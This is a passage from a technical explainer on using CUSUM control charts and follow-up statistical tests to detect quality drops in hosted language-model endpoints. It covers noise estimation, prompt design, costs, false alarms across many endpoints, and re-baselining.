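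An analyst can test whether a chart detects smaller changes by replaying months of recorded scores from a live endpoint, subtracting a few points from a chosen date onwards, and seeing when the chart raises an alarm. The analyst knows exactly when the change began, and the recorded scores keep the real day-to-day variation that simulated patients and randomly drawn batches leave out. AI Stupid Level reported this kind of test only for a fall of 50 points. None of these studies has reported one for a fall of two or three points, or for a gradual change, in a hosted model's scores.

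## How would one set up a chart for a hosted model, and what could it detect?

In this illustrative design, a company sends the same 200 prompts to one endpoint every day, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. Over a 100-day baseline, an average of 80% of the answers are right. The model's underlying pass rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the daily deviations are independent. The company uses a lower CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ to detect falls in quality.

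The run lengths below come from Siegmund's approximation and assume that the baseline is known exactly. To allow for the error in a 100-day baseline, the company could raise $h$ to about 6.3, which adds about three days to the delay in detecting a 4-point drop.

### Prompts, settings and cost

Two hundred different prompts are a better choice than 20 prompts sent ten times each. In their experiments with border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues detected changes better with five prompts sampled ten times each than with one prompt sampled 50 times, at the same cost. The prompts should be questions whose answers won't change, and the company should save every reply in full. During the baseline period, it should also send ten reserve prompts a day, using each only once. It will then have 1,000 answers from the old model to questions outside the fixed set, and it will need them after an alarm.

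Each request should state every setting. One of the product changes behind the 2026 complaints about Claude Code lowered its default "effort", which controls how much the model reasons before answering. Anthropic says Claude Code sends this value to the API as a parameter. A monitor that relied on Claude Code's default would therefore have measured the effect of the new setting rather than a change in the model.

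At GPT-4.1 prices, 200 short multiple-choice questions cost about 8 cents a day. Realistic programming tasks cost far more. MarginLab, a public tracker of Claude Code, runs 50 tasks a day, and its author wrote on Hacker News that this would cost $100 to $150 a day through the API. He found the daily results too noisy to be of much use and the weekly totals more sensitive. On Hacker News, a co-author of SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, advised running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day at MarginLab's price per task.

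### How noisy is the daily score?

The variance of the daily score has two parts, sampling noise and real variation between days:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \tau^2.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $n = 200$, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Adding the daily component of $\tau = 3$ points raises the standard deviation to $\sqrt{8 + 9} \approx 4.1$ points.

If the company overlooks the daily component and builds its chart on a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the allowance is only 0.34 true standard deviations and the threshold is 3.4. The one-sided ARL0 then falls from 938 days to about 82, so the company would investigate four or five false alarms a year.

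The company can fix this by estimating the standard deviation from the daily scores. A common method in quality control is to divide the average absolute difference between consecutive days by 1.128. In this design the average difference would be about 4.7 points, which gives the correct 4.1. Laney, a statistician and quality engineer, used the same idea to correct charts of proportions whose limits are too narrow because the underlying rate varies. When every day has the same number of prompts, his chart is identical to an ordinary chart of individual measurements. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* describes unusually tight limits as a warning sign of this problem. If scores on neighbouring days tended to be similar, the consecutive-day method would underestimate the noise, and the company would need the long-run variance instead.

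More prompts reduce only the sampling noise.

| Prompts per day | Sampling noise | Total standard deviation | Delay for a 4-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 5.0 points | 15 days |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 4.1 points | 11 days |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 3.6 points | 9 days |
| 1,600 | 1.0 point | 3.2 points | 7 days |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.0 points | 7 days |

Subtracting a control model's score can reduce the standard deviation below 3 points if both models share the same daily variation. Suppose the company sends 400 prompts to the endpoint and the same 400 to a control model, and the daily variation affects both scores equally. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, compared with 3.3 for the endpoint's score if it received all 800 requests. With only 200 prompts each, the difference has a standard deviation of 4.0 points, compared with 3.6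 for the endpoint's score if it received all 400 requests. If the models share only half of the daily variance, the standard deviation of the difference can't fall below 3 points, however many prompts the company sends.

A company that already monitors many endpoints can use the others as the control for each one. *A Nonparametric Adaptive EWMA Control Chart for Binary Monitoring* (Muritala, Brown and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2011 chart that plots each stream's deviation from the mean of all streams. If 25 endpoints share all their daily variation, the difference between one and the average of the other 24 has a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The comparison needs no extra requests, but it would hide a change that affected all 25.

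### What the chart would detect

The next table gives the average delay for three sizes of drop. In the last column, the drop affects one in six requests at random, so the overall pass rate falls by only a sixth as much. Anthropic's routing fault affected about that share of requests in its worst hour.

| Drop on affected requests | All requests affected | One in six affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 40 days | 483 days |
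| 4 points | 11 days | 261 days |
| 8 points | 4 days | 91 days |

The figures in the last column have little practical use, since an unchanged endpoint would trigger a false alarm after 938 days on average. The chart would also miss most short faults. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic added the instruction for shorter answers to Claude Code on April 16 and removed it on April 20. If a change like that lowered an endpoint's pass rate by 3 points for four days, the sum would rise by only about 0.9 on average.

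When a change affects only one kind of request, a separate chart for that kind can detect it much sooner. If an 8-point drop affects only long prompts, which make up a sixth of the 200 prompts, a chart of those 33 has a standard deviation of 7.5 points and detects the drop in about 9 days. The overall chart takes 91 days. Tessl (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its three changes to Claude Code affected different slices of traffic at different times, which made the combined effect look like broad, inconsistent degradation. Separate charts might have shown the pattern earlier, but they would not help if the provider misrouted requests at random.

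These delays depend heavily on the assumption that daily scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. If it were 8.4 points, as it was for the daily medians in AI Stupid Level's records, a 4-point drop would take about 42 days to detect, even without autocorrelation.

### Seventy-five charts at once

Suppose the company runs 75 such charts, one per endpoint, and the scores are independent across endpoints. If each chart has an ARL0 of 938 days, a false alarm comes every 12 or 13 days on average. To limit the whole set to one false alarm a year, each chart needs an ARL0 of $75 \times 365 = 27{,}375$ days, or 75 years, which requires a threshold of about 8.4.

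The higher threshold makes false alarms 29 times rarer, but raises the delay in detecting a one-sigma drop only from about 10 days to 17. With $k = 0.5$ and an unchanged endpoint, a sum at any high level has about a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$) of climbing one more unit before it falls back to zero, so each extra unit of threshold multiplies the ARL0 by about 2.7. After a one-sigma drop, the sum climbs half a unit a day, so each extra unit adds only two days to the delay.

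More generally, Lorden's formula implies that, for a chart tuned to the actual shift, multiplying the ARL0 by $R$ adds about

$$\frac{2\log R}{\delta^2}$$

measurements to the delay. With $R = 29$ and $\delta = 1$, this is 6.7 days. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, simulated a shift of half a standard deviation and found the predicted straight line when they plotted the delay against the logarithm of the ARL0. For a shift of that size, a tenfold increase in the ARL0 adds about 18 measurements.

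The logarithmic relationship holds only for shifts larger than the allowance. In the 200-prompt design, raising $h$ to 8.4 increases the delay from 11 days to 18 for a 4-point drop and from 4 days to 6 for an 8-point drop. For a 2-point drop, which is slightly smaller than the allowance, the delay increases from 40 days to 100. A chart tuned to a 2-point drop, with $k = 0.25$ and $h = 15.1$, would detect it in about 60 days at the same false-alarm rate.

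Whether one false alarm every 12 days is tolerable depends on how often endpoints really change. The log probability survey by Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint-year. If all of these were real and the charts caught every one, charts on 75 endpoints would raise about 65 correct alarms a year. With $h = 5$, they would also raise 29 false alarms, 31% of the total. If real changes were ten times rarer, 82% of alarms would be false. Raising the threshold to 8.4 reduces the false share to 1.5% at the surveyed rate and 13% at the lower rate.

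The false discovery rate is the expected share of reports that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no procedure with a finite ARL0 can limit this rate for a user who may report at any time. If nothing ever changes and the user waits for the first alarm, that alarm is certain to be false, even if it takes 10,000 measurements to arrive. They instead let the limit on the error grow in proportion to the expected length of monitoring. A user who accepts an error rate of $q$ and expects to monitor for at most $B$ days sets the level at $\alpha = q/B$.

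For $q = 10\%$ and $B = 365$ days, $\alpha$ is 1/3,650. Their method keeps an e-detector for each of the $K$ endpoints. It reports $j$ endpoints together if each one's evidence is at least

$$\frac{K}{\alpha j}.$$

With 75 endpoints, flagging just one takes evidence of about 274,000, while flagging five at once takes only about 55,000 for each. These values correspond to CUSUM thresholds of 12.5 and 10.9, and to delays of about 25 and 22 days for a one-sigma drop. The streams need not be independent, as long as each e-detector remains valid given the data from all of them. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) covers the related problem of streams that join and leave, as endpoints do when providers launch and retire models.

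If a provider changes all its endpoints together, pooling their scores detects the change much faster. The average of 25 independent endpoints has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so a 2-point drop in all of them takes about 3 days to detect instead of 40. But if the endpoints share the daily variation, the average still has a standard deviation of 3.1 points and detection takes 22 days.

Muritala and colleagues pool streams without assuming a distribution. They count how many measurements since the first day are at or above their stream's normal median, standardize the total, and smooth it with an EWMA. When nothing has changed, each measurement has a 50% chance of being counted. In simulations with a target ARL0 of 370, the chart took 23 to 30 samples to detect a rise in that chance to 55%, and 3 to 6 to detect a rise to 70%. The method assumes independent streams and a known median.

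It also has two weaknesses for long-term monitoring. First, the running total includes all past results, so a long normal history dilutes a later change. Second, the chart's suggested limits are about 1.4 standard deviations, and the mean time for such a total to cross any limit above 1 standard deviation is theoretically infinite. The target ARL0 of 370, which was obtained by simulation, therefore presumably depends on when the simulations stopped. A CUSUM of the daily count across streams would avoid both problems.

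### Why an alarm can't confirm itself

After an alarm, it is tempting to run a significance test on the scores that caused it. Such a test will almost always agree with the chart, even when the alarm is false. Suppose the sum was last at zero $m$ days before the alarm. To reach 5 with an allowance of 0.5 a day, the scores since then must lie at least $5 + 0.5m$ standard deviations below the baseline in total. An ordinary test divides this total by $\sqrt m$, which gives at least

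$$\frac{5}{\sqrt m} + \frac{\sqrt m}{2} \ge \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16.$$

The chart raises an alarm because the scores were low, so those same scores are not further evidence of a change. Every alarm appears significant, with a one-sided p-value below 0.001, whatever its cause. At $m = 10$, a false alarm looks like a drop of 4.1 points.

Dating the change has a similar problem. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, prove that for a chart with a finite ARL0, no set of dates up to the alarm can have a guaranteed chance of containing the true date, because the change may not have happened yet. Such a guarantee is possible if the alarm came after a real change. Their method tests each possible date and keeps those that the data do not rule out. It works with any detection rule but requires knowledge of, or assumptions about, the distribution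 of the data before the change. The company should therefore confirm the change with new data before using the old data to date it.

### From alarm to new baseline

The easiest thing to check is the company's own test software. The company should look for changes in the prompts, settings, software libraries and marking script, and re-mark some archived answers. It should also count failed requests. If 20 of the 200 requests fail and the script marks them wrong, the pass rate falls by 8 points. AI Stupid Level separates provider errors, malformed requests, invalid credentials, exhausted quotas and network faults from wrong answers, and leaves a failure unassigned when the cause is unclear.

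Several possible causes of a drop can coincide, as they did in late January 2026. A member of the Claude Code team wrote on Hacker News that a fault introduced on January 26 in the software around the model had been rolled back on January 28. That same day, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) reported a separate incident that affected both the API and Claude Code. A tracker running through Claude Code could have recorded a drop for either reason, even if the model had stayed the same.

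If the test software is sound, the company should send the reserve prompts to see whether quality fell outside the original 200 as well.

Meanwhile, the company collects new answers to the fixed prompts and compares them with archived ones in a two-sample test. The new answers must cover several days, because all the answers from one day share that day's variation. For the same reason, a permutation test should shuffle whole days, not single answers. To have an 80% chance of confirming a 4-point drop, at a 5% risk of a false positive, the company needs about seven days with 200 prompts a day, and would still need four days with unlimited prompts.

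With many charts, this second stage is an alternative to raising the threshold. With $h = 5$, the 75 charts produce 29 false alarms a year, of which one or two would pass the confirmation test. A real 4-point drop takes 11 days to trigger an alarm and seven more to confirm, the same 18 days as with a threshold of 8.4. The two-stage approach warns earlier but requires a follow-up about every 12 days.

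Comparing providers can then help locate the cause. If an open-weight model gets worse at one host but not at others, that host is probably the cause. If it gets worse everywhere, the company should check its own software again before suspecting that all the hosts changed. Border inputs can make this comparison cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues found that a border input for a model at one provider was more likely to be one for the same model at another provider (an odds ratio of 2.40). They found almost no such link between different models (1.07).

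The company's response in the meantime depends on the risk. Possible responses listed by Xie are recalibration, an audit, human review, switching to a fallback and suspending a feature. A customer-service bot might need only an audit, while a medical application might need to switch to a fallback at once.

If the company finds no change, it resets the sum to zero and keeps the old baseline. If it confirms a change and decides to keep using the model, it needs a new baseline. The new baseline should use only scores collected after the alarm, because the scores that triggered the alarm are probably lower than the model's new average. Including them would set the baseline too low and make the next drop harder to detect.

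The company has little protection while it collects a new 100-day baseline. If an endpoint changed every 14 months, as the survey's figures suggest, the company would spend about a quarter of its time collecting baselines. It could start sooner with 25 days of scores and a threshold of about 8.6, then lower the threshold as more scores arrive. It should also keep the old baseline and archive so that it can easily recognize a return to the old scores if the provider reverses the change.
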